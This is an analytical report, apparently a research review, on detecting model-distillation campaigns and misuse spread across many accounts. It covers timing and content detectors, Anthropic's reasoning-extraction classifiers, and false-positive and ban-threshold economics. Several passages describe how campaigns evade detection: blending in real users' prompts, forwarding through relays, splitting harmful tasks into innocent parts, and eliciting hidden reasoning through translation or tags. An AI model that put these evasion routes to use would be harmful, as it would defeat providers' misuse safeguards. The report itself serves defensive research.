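The group of 16 looks like somebody comparing models by sending each question to all of them at once, which is ordinary for a researcher. Nobody outside Chutes can tell who runs the two relays or whether they break any rule. Rotation is a standard feature of the open-source gateways that relays often use. New API's documentation lists it as a menu option described as "Use each key in sequence", and a company might choose it just to balance its own workload.

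### Why the search for planted rotations failed

The search without a seed missed the planted rotation in all three hours. Khilar's estimate of how long such a search needs helps to explain why:

time needed = κ² × *N* × τ ÷ θ²

Here *N* is the number of accounts, τ is how long an account's activity tends to stay the same (about five seconds in the Chutes log), and θ is the strength of the wave. The constant κ corrects for uneven traffic. Khilar measured κ as 1.9 in simulation but had to raise it to 3.2 after the first hour of real data. This increase makes every search almost three times as long.

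With the new constant, the formula predicts that the relay of 46 accounts, with a strength of 6.8, would become visible among 3,014 accounts after 59 minutes, and it appeared after 60. The weaker relay of 56 accounts would have needed 102 minutes among all the accounts, so the planned one-hour search missed it. Among the 867 busier accounts, the predicted time for that relay was 29 minutes, but it took 60. The planted rotations had a strength of only about 2.7, and the formula predicts that they would have needed more than six hours.

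If the formula still holds for a large provider with many more accounts, finding even the stronger relay would take about 33 hours among 100,000 active accounts and nearly two weeks among a million. The relay would also have to keep using the same accounts throughout the search. Khilar notes that Anthropic's classifiers often ban a distillation account within two hours, so a search without a seed is mainly useful for finding pools that other methods miss.

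### How far to trust the results

Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 52 of 68 held. Publishing the 16 failures makes the work more credible, but the share that held isn't an accuracy rate, because some predictions were easy and some were that a method would fail. The corrected formula passed its tests in the two reserved hours mostly by predicting that the search would find nothing within the hour.

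One person designed the dispatchers, simulated the campaigns and built the detectors, so the planted pools may resemble what the detectors were designed to find. The five new dispatchers in the third live run are a useful but small check on this. The two real relays are better evidence that such patterns occur outside the simulations, although nobody has confirmed what these relays are. Three hours is also a small sample of traffic that, as Nixon and colleagues show, changes with time of day, day of the week and season.

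The test accounts were also busier than many of those in Anthropic's disclosures. Khilar's production test excluded any account with fewer than ten requests in the hour. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 36 an hour on the campaign's busiest day and Zhipu's about 12, so both would have qualified. Moonshot's averaged one request every four hours. Fewer than one in ten of Moonshot's accounts would have sent anything for it in a 20-minute period, so there would have been little timing data to compare unless the accounts also sent requests for other customers.

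Khilar's tests also assume that one provider sees every request, which isn't true of a pool that mixes API accounts with cloud accounts.

### An honest company looks the same

The honest company was the easiest pool to grow from a seed. Its accounts were ranked with an AUC of 1.00 in both phases of the third live run, and in the lightly loaded run only its accounts appeared at the top of the ranking. If a content alarm falsely flagged two of a company's accounts, the provider could use timing to find all the others within minutes, and each would look as suspicious as the first two.

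Timing, like a shared payment card, can show that one system controls several accounts, but not what that system is for. Providers already know which keys belong to the same organisation, so the difficult cases are honest systems, such as routers and agencies, that spread work across separately registered accounts. Khilar found one rotation among real accounts in each of the three hours of Chutes data, so such systems may be common enough to cause many misleading alarms.

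Khilar therefore advises against banning accounts automatically on timing evidence. The provider should start from an abuse alert, use timing to find other accounts that may belong to the same pool, and have a person review those accounts.

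## What do the requests themselves reveal when each account sends little?

Khilar recommends starting an investigation from an abuse alert, but a single request often gives no reason to raise one. In February 2026 Anthropic published an example based on prompts it had seen used at scale. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A bank or a marketing agency might well write the same prompt. Anthropic called the activity distillation because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability.

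If 300 accounts sent 30,000 such requests between them, each account sent an average of only 100, about as many as a real analyst might send in a busy week. A reviewer who looked at any one of these accounts alone would probably see no reason to investigate further.

The easiest pattern to find is text that many accounts repeat word for word. Khilar writes that Alibaba's accounts were linked by the fixed instruction they all sent. But thousands of unconnected customers who use the same coding tool also send identical instructions, because the tool's developer wrote them. Searching for exact matches also misses reworded text, so researchers have looked for ways to combine weaker evidence.

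### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score. Honest requests average 0 and typically stray from that by about 1. A campaign's requests average slightly more, an amount *e*. After *v* requests, the campaign's total is about *e* × *v*, while the chance variation in the total is only about √*v*, because high and low scores partly cancel. The strength of the evidence is therefore

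score = (*e* × *v*) ÷ √*v* = *e* × √*v*

In this example, a campaign uses 100 accounts at a provider that has 10,000. Every account sends 100 requests a week, *e* is 0.1, and the alarm goes off at a score of 4, which about one honest account in 30,000 would reach by chance.

| Requests examined together | Number of requests | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One campaign account | 100 | 1 |
| All 100 campaign accounts | 10,000 | 10 |
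| The campaign and 100 honest accounts | 20,000 | 7.1 |
| All 10,000 accounts | 1,000,000 | 1 |

A single campaign account scores far below the alarm threshold of 4, and about one in six honest accounts scores at least as high as it does. The campaign account would need 16 weeks to reach the threshold. Taken together, the 100 campaign accounts easily pass it within the first week, even if the provider has mixed in as many honest accounts. But if the provider examines all its traffic at once, the campaign again goes undetected.

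So the provider needs to group accounts by something other than their scores, such as a shared card, coordinated timing or similar requests. Among 10,000 honest accounts, the 100 with the highest scores would average about 2.7 by luck, and their combined score would be about 27, far above the real campaign's 10.

The formula also assumes that honest requests vary independently. They don't quite, because students get the same homework and colleagues work on the same project. If any two requests in a group have a small correlation *ρ*, the score becomes

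score = *e* × √*v* ÷ √(1 + (*v* − 1) × *ρ*)

A correlation of only 0.001 among honest customers lowers the campaign's score from 10 to 3, which is below the alarm threshold. More requests would hardly help, because the score could never rise above about 3.2. Detection therefore depends heavily on how much honest customers resemble one another.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

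Early detectors watched one customer at a time. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the customer's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve in ordinary use, but often don't when a program generates queries to copy a model. An operator who splits the queries across many accounts leaves each account with too few distances to test.

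Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test a window of 1,500 requests instead, which may come from one account or from many. Software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that requests with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a batch of past honest requests:

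discrepancy = average similarity within the honest batch + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window contains ordinary requests, the three averages nearly cancel, so the discrepancy is small. The detector raises an alarm when the discrepancy is larger than 95% of those measured between pairs of honest batches. It needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because a new campaign may look different from earlier ones.

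The researchers tried it on 14 combinations of attack queries and honest ones, and adapted PRADA to the same task for comparison.

| Attacker's share of the window | Caught by the new detector | Caught by adapted PRADA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59% | 19% |
| 10% | 94% | 25% |
| 25% | 100% | 58% |
| 50% | 100% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |

A window that covers many accounts helps a lot against a campaign like Moonshot's. At six requests a day, one of its accounts would take 250 days to fill a window. The whole pool, at about 30,000 requests a day, would fill one in a little over an hour. But those requests would be mixed with other customers' requests, and at a large provider they would make up far less than 5% of the traffic.

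With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window, a provider that receives 100 million requests a day would also get about 200 false alarms a day, because those requests would fill about 67,000 windows of 1,500. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the accounts responsible. If the attacker sends 5% of the requests in a window, the other 1,425 are legitimate.

The false-alarm rate is probably higher on real traffic than in these tests, because real traffic changes from week to week. Most of the honest requests in the tests came from fixed collections, such as film reviews and news articles, and the researchers drew both the reference batches and the honest test windows from the same collection. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on weekly traffic from WildChat, the test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time and caught a planted maths campaign in 60% of weeks.

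A provider may also want to know how much abuse its detectors miss. Khilar cites a method by Herley that bounds the abusive share of mixed traffic without labelled examples. The bound can't identify which accounts are abusive, but the provider could compare it with the share of traffic its detectors flag.

### Finding the accounts that move together

In the content-only study, Khilar also tried to identify the campaign accounts. For each test, Khilar planted 50 of them among real WildChat users, again counting each IP address as an account. Together the 50 accounts sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each, which matched the volume of ordinary users.

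The detector summarises the topics of each account's requests and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that have all shifted away from normal in the same direction. Some honest group will always stand out, such as a class with a homework deadline, so the detector raises an alarm only if the group is more unusual than nearly all of the most unusual groups in past weeks. Khilar calls this threshold the "benign-coordination barrier".

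Over 24 weeks of traffic, the detector caught campaigns that sent generated maths problems in 93% of weeks and generated coding tasks in 62%, with false alarms in under 1%. Detectors that judged accounts separately caught almost nothing. A campaign with a broad mixture of tasks also escaped, because its requests weren't all skewed in the same direction. When the detector raised an alarm, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or roughly 6 to 15.

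That is enough to start a wider search. In another test, Khilar gave the software 30% of a campaign's accounts and had it look for other accounts whose requests had shifted in the same direction. It found 96 to 100% of the campaign, but Khilar had specified how many accounts to find.

Mixing ordinary prompts into every account made the first detector much weaker. Khilar's revised detector considers only the direction in which an account has moved from normal, not how far. Khilar then tested both detectors on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design them. The table includes the campaign's gain, which Khilar measured by training a small model on 3,000 of the collected answers and testing it on school maths problems.

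| Requests sent | Caught by the first detector | Caught by the revised detector | Gain in maths score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems from a public dataset | 86% | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half maths problems, half real users' prompts | 0% | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' prompts, weighted towards maths | 0% | 4% | 2.2 points |
| An honest team testing a model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | not applicable |
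| No planted group (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | not applicable |

Among the campaigns that evaded every detector, the best kept 42% of the gain. This is encouraging for providers, but the evidence is thin because the student was a very small model and a gain of 2.2 points is about nine of the 400 test problems. Larger students that already had the skill, and only needed to learn how to present an answer, did just as well with disguised requests.

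The revised detector flagged the honest team every time, because it detects coordinated changes of topic but doesn't identify what the answers are for. This is a serious problem, and the timing methods had a similar one with honest companies.

Detection is also harder when the campaign makes up a small share of the accounts. The planted accounts made up 14 to 50% of each group that Khilar examined. At shares of 2.5% or below, no version had both few false alarms and a good chance of catching the campaign, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. The evidence was still present, since the first detector's score for the true group stayed above the alarm threshold at every size tested. But the software could no longer find that group, much as honest accounts outscored the real campaign by chance in the earlier example.

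A slowly growing campaign can also distort the provider's baseline for normal traffic. When Khilar let one build up during the weeks used to set the threshold, the revised detector's success fell from 98% to 32%. A provider can limit this by keeping old reference data unchanged and checking whether its thresholds have drifted.

### What Anthropic's classifiers look for

A campaign is much easier to detect if every request has to contain something unusual. Distillers especially want the reasoning Claude produces before it answers. API customers normally receive this reasoning encrypted or summarized, so a distiller has to get Claude to write it out.

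Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new defences against distillation. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives many of the details. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. A two-stage classifier now blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside special tags.

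In the earlier formula, such a request might have an *e* of 3 instead of 0.1. Two of them would score 4.2 and set off the alarm, so spreading them over thousands of accounts does little to avoid detection.

The two stages keep errors and costs down. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a safeguard against jailbreaks in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The distillation classifier may work the same way. If the first stage sent 5% of honest requests to the second, and the second blocked 2% of those, customers would lose 0.1% of their honest requests.

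Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of distillation accounts, "often in less than two hours" after they began, according to a passage that Khilar quotes. In two hours, an account sending requests at the average rate on Alibaba's busiest day would send about 70. A Moonshot account would probably send none. Bans this fast must therefore mostly affect busy accounts or accounts that the provider has already linked to others.

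New accounts deserve extra suspicion because Anthropic finds distillation most concentrated among them, according to its *Preserved thinking*. On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it to continue a conversation, so a banned distiller can't easily continue its transcripts from a new account.

Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A campaign that collects ordinary answers, as Moonshot's forwarding did, could continue without affecting this figure. If some distillers have switched to methods Anthropic doesn't recognise, the real reduction is smaller.

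### Is the error rate per request or per account?

According to 许, the classifier that blocks extraction attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This is almost certainly a share of requests rather than accounts. The article connects the same 0.1% limit with Anthropic's decision to charge for blocked requests. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes classifiers that decline one request at a time and label each refusal with a category, such as extracting reasoning or helping to build a competing model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) treats blocked outputs separately from action against accounts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also reports the refusal rate of an earlier Anthropic safeguard as a share of traffic, at 0.38%.

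The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic wrongly bans fewer than one honest customer in a thousand, even though Khilar's timing paper mentions the 0.1% rate and the bans in one sentence. At 0.1% per request, an honest developer who sends 3,000 requests would have about three of them blocked. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one block would be 95%. A provider that banned every account after its first block would lose most of its busy customers.

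The errors probably aren't independent, though. Anthropic warns developers that a field called "reasoning" in the output format can trigger a refusal, as can a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers. Honest programmers use both, and if a company's standard instructions include one, the classifier may block a large share of that company's requests while nearly everyone else has none blocked. Repeated blocks are therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem, at least until someone checks whether they all come from the same template.

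### Tasks split into innocent parts

Misuse other than distillation can be harder to reconstruct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding, noting whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both detection rates are measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so they don't account for harm that both methods missed.

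Splitting the work is a poor strategy for the operator if each conversation is recognisably harmful. If misses are independent, the chance that five such conversations all escape detection is 0.22⁵, or about one in 2,000. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods hadn't found.

Splitting a task across accounts helps the operator when each part looks harmless. One account might ask for a polite message from a bank, another for a web form that accepts card details, and a third for a program that sends text messages in bulk. Banks and shops have legitimate uses for all three. Together the requests suggest a scam, but no single conversation does, and their wording differs so much that a search for similar text wouldn't connect them.

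Attackers have split up harmful work within conversations as well as across accounts. In 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. They divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

A provider can't check every combination of accounts for requests that fit together, because 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion groups of three. It has to link accounts first by other means, such as a shared device, a shared payment card or similar timing, and then have a classifier assess their requests as if one person had sent them. The input would also need to include how strong the link is. Otherwise, the classifier might mistake unrelated requests from three customers for parts of one plot.

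Khilar's study and the one by Liu and colleagues both measured error rates on planted copying campaigns, so those rates don't apply to this problem. Pooling across accounts also works best with many requests, but some dangerous projects need very few.

### Relays that mix a campaign with real customers

A relay account mixes requests from many people, which dilutes the evidence of any one campaign. Suppose a relay uses 200 accounts that each send 1,000 requests, and 50 of each account's requests belong to a campaign with an *e* of 0.1. One account scores 0.16, and all 200 together score only 2.2. If the provider could separate out the campaign's 10,000 requests, those alone would score 10.

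The provider could try sorting each account's requests into streams that share the same instructions, project or language, and then comparing streams instead of accounts. This would suit cases where a lab sends its own prompts through a relay. If the sorting was right, the provider would also avoid blaming the relay's other customers for the lab's requests.

Sorting doesn't help when the campaign consists of real users' requests, as Moonshot's forwarding did. Khilar proves a limit for the extreme case, in which the campaign's requests follow exactly the same pattern as some honest group's:

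greatest possible chance of catching the campaign = false-alarm rate ÷ chance that the honest group appears

If such an honest group appears in one week in five and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, no test of the requests alone can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time.

Real relays may not reach this extreme. An operator might forward only the most valuable requests, or switch between customers in a way that no single user's requests would. Khilar didn't simulate a relay and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment. For now, the metadata and timing of forwarded requests seem more promising than their text.

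### Privacy when a provider compares customers' text

All these comparisons require software to process the requests of honest customers, who greatly outnumber everyone else. The simplest kind of pooling needs little storage, because a provider can calculate *e* × √*v* by scoring each request as it arrives and keeping only a running total and a count for each account. This could even work for customers with zero data retention, if their contracts allow it.

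To compare what different accounts ask about, a provider usually needs an embedding of each request or a summary of each account's topics. These are not anonymous, because software can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. A provider that promises not to store prompts would be interpreting that promise loosely if it kept embeddings of them.

Khilar warns that monitoring everyone's requests together can also open side channels that leak information between customers. For example, if a provider immediately blocked any unusual text that had already appeared on several accounts, a customer could send a guess at a competitor's prompt and see whether the provider blocked it. The provider can reduce this risk by not reacting automatically to a match.

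European data protection law adds further limits. Prompts may contain names, medical details or other people's messages, and the provider needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses them for. When it handles personal data for a business customer, it generally has to follow that customer's instructions, so the contract should mention abuse detection across accounts. Confidentiality matters even without personal data, because an investigator reviewing a suspected group of accounts may read the plans of two rival companies.

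A provider could have software compare requests first and show a reviewer only wording that appears on at least 20 accounts, along with the number of accounts. The reviewer would open full conversations only if that wording justified it. Reviewers would then not read most honest customers' text, but the search would miss any pool with fewer than 20 accounts.

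## What do false alarms cost, and where should the threshold lie?

Every detection method described so far flags some honest customers, so a provider has to decide how sure it needs to be before acting on a flag. That depends on how much a mistake would harm the customer and how much harm an abuser would do if left alone.

### How many flagged accounts are honest

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are abusive, and a detector that catches 90% of the abusive ones. The detector's false-positive rate determines how many honest accounts it also flags.

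| False-positive rate | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |

This provider has 199 honest customers for every abusive one, so if it wrongly flags even 1% of the honest customers, they outnumber the abusers it catches by more than two to one.

Precision also falls when the provider drives abusers away. If only 500 abusive accounts were left, the same detector with the 0.1% rate would flag 450 of them and about 1,000 honest ones, and its precision would drop from 82% to 31%.

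Running the detector repeatedly produces more false alarms. If it ran every week and its errors were independent, a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag about 5% of honest customers, or some 50,000 people, at least once a year. In practice it would probably flag fewer people, because the errors would fall repeatedly on the same unusual customers.

Errors per request add up even faster. If Anthropic's distillation classifier wrongly blocked requests at its published limit of 0.1%, customers who each sent 10,000 honest requests would have ten blocked on average, and a rule that banned anyone with five blocks would remove about 97% of them. A limit on the share of blocked requests would be fairer to busy accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* ties warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account, but doesn't specify whether those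 thresholds are counts or shares.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to derive a threshold from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that an account is abusive, *C* the cost of acting against an honest customer and *L* the loss from leaving an abuser alone. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *C*

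expected cost of doing nothing = *p* × *L*

The provider should act when acting has the lower expected cost, which happens when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If missing an abuser and wrongly acting against an honest customer are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of abuse. If missing an abuser is much worse, the provider should act even when the customer is probably honest. The harm doesn't have to be financial. Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

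The table applies the formula with invented costs. The loss is lower for the identity check because some abusers would pass it.

| Action | Cost if the customer is honest (*C*) | Loss prevented if not (*L*) | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban a free account opened today | $20 | $500 | 4% |
| Ban a developer's paid account | $2,000 | $500 | 80% |
| Ban a company with 60 users | $24,000 | $500 | 98% |
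| Ask a developer to confirm their identity | $5 | $300 | 1.6% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged account has on average a 31% chance of being abusive, which is easily high enough to justify an identity check but far too low to justify banning a developer. At a rate of 0.1%, the average chance is 82%, just above the threshold for a ban.

Banning all 5,495 accounts flagged at the lower rate would still be a mistake, because the threshold applies to each account's probability of abuse, not to the group's average. For example, 4,000 of them might have a 97% chance of being abusive and the other 1,495 only about 41%. If the provider banned the 4,000 and checked the rest, it would wrongly ban about 120 customers instead of 995.

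The loss in the formula should be the harm the action prevents. Qian thought the relay supply chain could replace a banned relay within hours. If a ban interrupts an operator only briefly, it might prevent $50 of harm instead of $500, and the threshold for the developer's account rises to about 98%. Banning a whole pool of accounts prevents more harm, which is one reason to investigate the links between accounts before acting.

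Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad applicant and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank is left with the same amount of money either way. A provider would make a similar mistake if it counted a developer's fees both as a cost of banning them and as a gain from leaving the account open.

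The threshold also depends on whose losses the provider counts. A provider that bans an honest developer may lose a few hundred dollars in fees, while the developer loses working days and perhaps customers. If the provider counts only its own loss, say $240, its threshold falls from 80% to 32%. It has little contractual reason to count the developer's losses. Anthropic, for example, accepts no liability for losses from a suspension.

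Providers that can't put figures on these costs can work out their ratio from the threshold they already use. A provider that bans at 80% certainty is treating a wrongful ban as four times as bad as a missed abuser, and one that bans at 99% is treating it as 99 times as bad. These ratios are easier to argue about than dollar amounts.

### When a score isn't a probability

The formula needs a real probability, but a detector's score may not be one. Abusive accounts are rare, so developers often train a detector on equal numbers of abusive and honest examples. The detector then scores accounts as if half of them were abusive.

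Elkan proves how to correct for this. The simplest way to write the correction uses odds:

true odds = odds from the score × (real odds of abuse ÷ odds of abuse in the training data)

A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1, but among the provider's accounts they are 1 to 199. The true odds are therefore 19 to 199, which is a probability of 8.7%. A provider that read the score as a 95% probability would ban this customer, but the evidence justifies a check at most.

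Treating details as independent, as in the sign-up example, also distorts the probabilities. Elkan notes that such methods tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases in the right order. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment. A provider could have people review a sample of accounts at each score, and start banning developers only at the score where at least four in five turn out to be abusive.

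### When the possible harm is catastrophic

A loss of $500 might be a fair estimate for an account that resells cheap tokens, but not for a case like the one in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, where the worst outcome is an epidemic.

If such a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a wrongful ban costs $2,000, the threshold depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely an abusive account is to cause the catastrophe.

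| Chance that an abusive account causes the catastrophe | Expected loss (*L*) | Ban above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | $10 million | 0.02% |
| One in a billion | $10,000 | 17% |
| One in a trillion | $10 | 99.5% |

Providers can't tell from past records which row is right, because they have no history of such catastrophes to count. But a provider using the first row would ban everyone, since even a randomly chosen account has a 0.5% chance of being abusive, while one using the last row would ban almost no one.

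A threshold as low as 0.02% would also be hard to apply. To check that a group of accounts carried that much risk, reviewers would have to look through about 5,000 accounts for each abuser and recognise the abuser among them.

If the first row is true, the calculation supports closing the service, but it assumes that the danger is spread evenly over all abusive accounts. Most of those accounts are probably reselling access to programmers, and the risk of an epidemic is concentrated in the few that ask about dangerous biology. A provider can estimate the risk for those requests separately and restrict only the dangerous work, with far less harm to everyone else. The harm to an honest virologist could still be large, and the right value of *L* would remain a judgement about how much risk to accept.

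### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic has published ban counts for four six-month periods, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and that page's January and July 2026 updates. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed, as a share of appeals | Reversed, as a share of bans |
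| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 0.12% for late 2025 is Anthropic's error rate only if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and only 3.6% of banned users appealed. An honest user may not bother to appeal if the account was free or a rival's product is good enough. Those who did appeal may have faced a wait, since Anthropic's help page has carried a notice that replies are slower than normal.

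The 3.3% has a different problem, because people who appeal aren't typical of people who get banned. Honest customers have more reason to appeal, so mistaken bans are more common among appeals than among all bans. Reviewers can also reject an honest customer who can't prove innocence, or restore an abuser who tells a convincing story. Some appeals may still have been undecided when the period ended.

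A rough calculation shows how much the missing information matters. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, then

wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic's published figures for late 2025 are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of those appeals succeeded, there were about 3,800 wrongful bans, or 0.26% of the total. If one in ten appealed and 30% of those appeals succeeded, there were about 57,000, or 3.9%.

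The total number of bans is a poor denominator for the reversal rate. In February 2026, Anthropic described how resellers replace each banned account with a new one, so a single operator may account for thousands of bans, all of accounts with no honest owner to appeal. If 90% of the bans in early 2026 were of farmed accounts, the 42,000 reversals would be 3.7% of the remaining bans, ten times the share in the table.

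None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, either. Calculating one requires the number of honest accounts, which the reports don't give. For example, 42,000 wrongful bans would be 0.04% of 100 million honest accounts, but 0.4% of 10 million.

The figures also cover far more than credential abuse. The 2026 updates list breaches of the usage policy, the consumer and commercial terms, and the rules on supported regions. The two earlier reports mention only the usage policy, so some of the growth may come from counting more kinds of ban. A detector of resold keys could perform much better or much worse than the average across all these bans.

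Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them, and the published totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic could estimate the share of bans that are mistaken much better by having staff re-examine a random sample, whether or not anyone appealed. If 30 of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%.

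### Developers and companies banned by mistake

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company with more than 60 Claude accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email cited a breach of the usage policy without saying which rule, and the only way to appeal was a Google Form. Staff lost their saved conversations and the integrations they used every day. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. Belo's complaint had spread widely by then, and Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether the publicity had helped. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation* reports that the suspension was a false positive.

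In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a forum user, alpinisme, described a similar case at an agricultural technology company, though nobody has confirmed the story. About 70 people woke up to separate emails, each linking to a personal appeal form. The user began searching recent activity for a possible cause before learning from colleagues that everyone had lost access. The company's administrators had received no warning, and more than a day after appealing, the company had received no reply.

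According to Anthropic's current help page, a member whose own account is in good standing can see which organisation is on hold because of unusual activity and request a review. Most banned individuals can export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

A fault in a provider's own systems can affect many customers at once. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced that an issue had caused it to "incorrectly suspend" some accounts. According to the timeline in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), OpenAI took almost five hours after identifying the problem to confirm that access had been restored, and it still had to repair subscriptions and credits. OpenAI didn't publish the number of people affected.

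A mistaken ban can cut a user off from more than an AI service. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, Google disabled a developer's whole account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google told the developer, named Noah, that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to its systems for detecting hijacked accounts, not to his use of AI. It restored the account within a day.

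Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Many people who shared the story wrongly believed he had lost his whole Google account.

Google says that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. This limits the harm from a wrongful ban, but it doesn't help when a different system wrongly flags the account as hijacked. Google also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form.

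These cases are probably known only because they were publicized, so they can't be used to estimate how often mistakes happen. But they show that even customers who get public attention may wait most of a day. For a company that has built its work around one model, that delay may cost more than a year of subscription fees.

### Who bears most of the errors

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Of the 995,000 honest accounts in the first example, suppose 5% belong to people who travel constantly or share an internet address with many strangers. If the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of these accounts and 0.026% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but about three quarters of the false alarms would fall on that 5% of accounts.

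Many of these customers can do little about it. Students and mobile users don't choose to share an IP address, and a traveller who sensibly uses a VPN on hotel wifi looks more suspicious as a result.

People with ties to unsupported countries face a further risk, because Anthropic's help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among its reasons for a ban. That rule could apply to somebody who lives in a supported country but opened an account on a trip to an unsupported one, or to somebody near a border whose phone connects to a mast on the other side.

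Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders living outside Russia. One, in New Zealand on a four-year visa, said Anthropic banned him immediately after he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia described the same thing. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and the policy restricts locations without mentioning citizenship.

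Meduza couldn't establish what caused the bans, and Anthropic had not commented. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check even though Anthropic doesn't support China either, so a passport from an unsupported country doesn't always lead to a ban. Other signals may have contributed, but a Russian passport could easily raise a risk score, because many Russian users of Claude are probably in Russia and connecting through a VPN. That inference is wrong for an emigrant, and proof of residence would be better evidence of where someone lives than a passport.

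### Declined cards and locked televisions

Google compared its system to how "a bank monitors for fraudulent account access". Banks accept many false alarms, and Elkan's example of card payments helps explain why. He supposes that refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud and help catch a criminal. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount.

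With those figures, a bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%. The threshold falls to about 15% for a $100 payment and about 4% for a $1,000 payment. The bank would therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that had a 95% chance of being legitimate. An example by scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, also makes the cost of an error depend on the size of the payment.

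An AI provider can apply this idea by requiring less evidence to pause an expensive surge in use than to pause a small one. But the 4% threshold isn't suitable for bans, because a banned company is likely to lose far more than $20. A shopper whose card fails can often confirm the payment or use another card within minutes, while a banned company may have its instructions, tools and conversation history stored with one provider.

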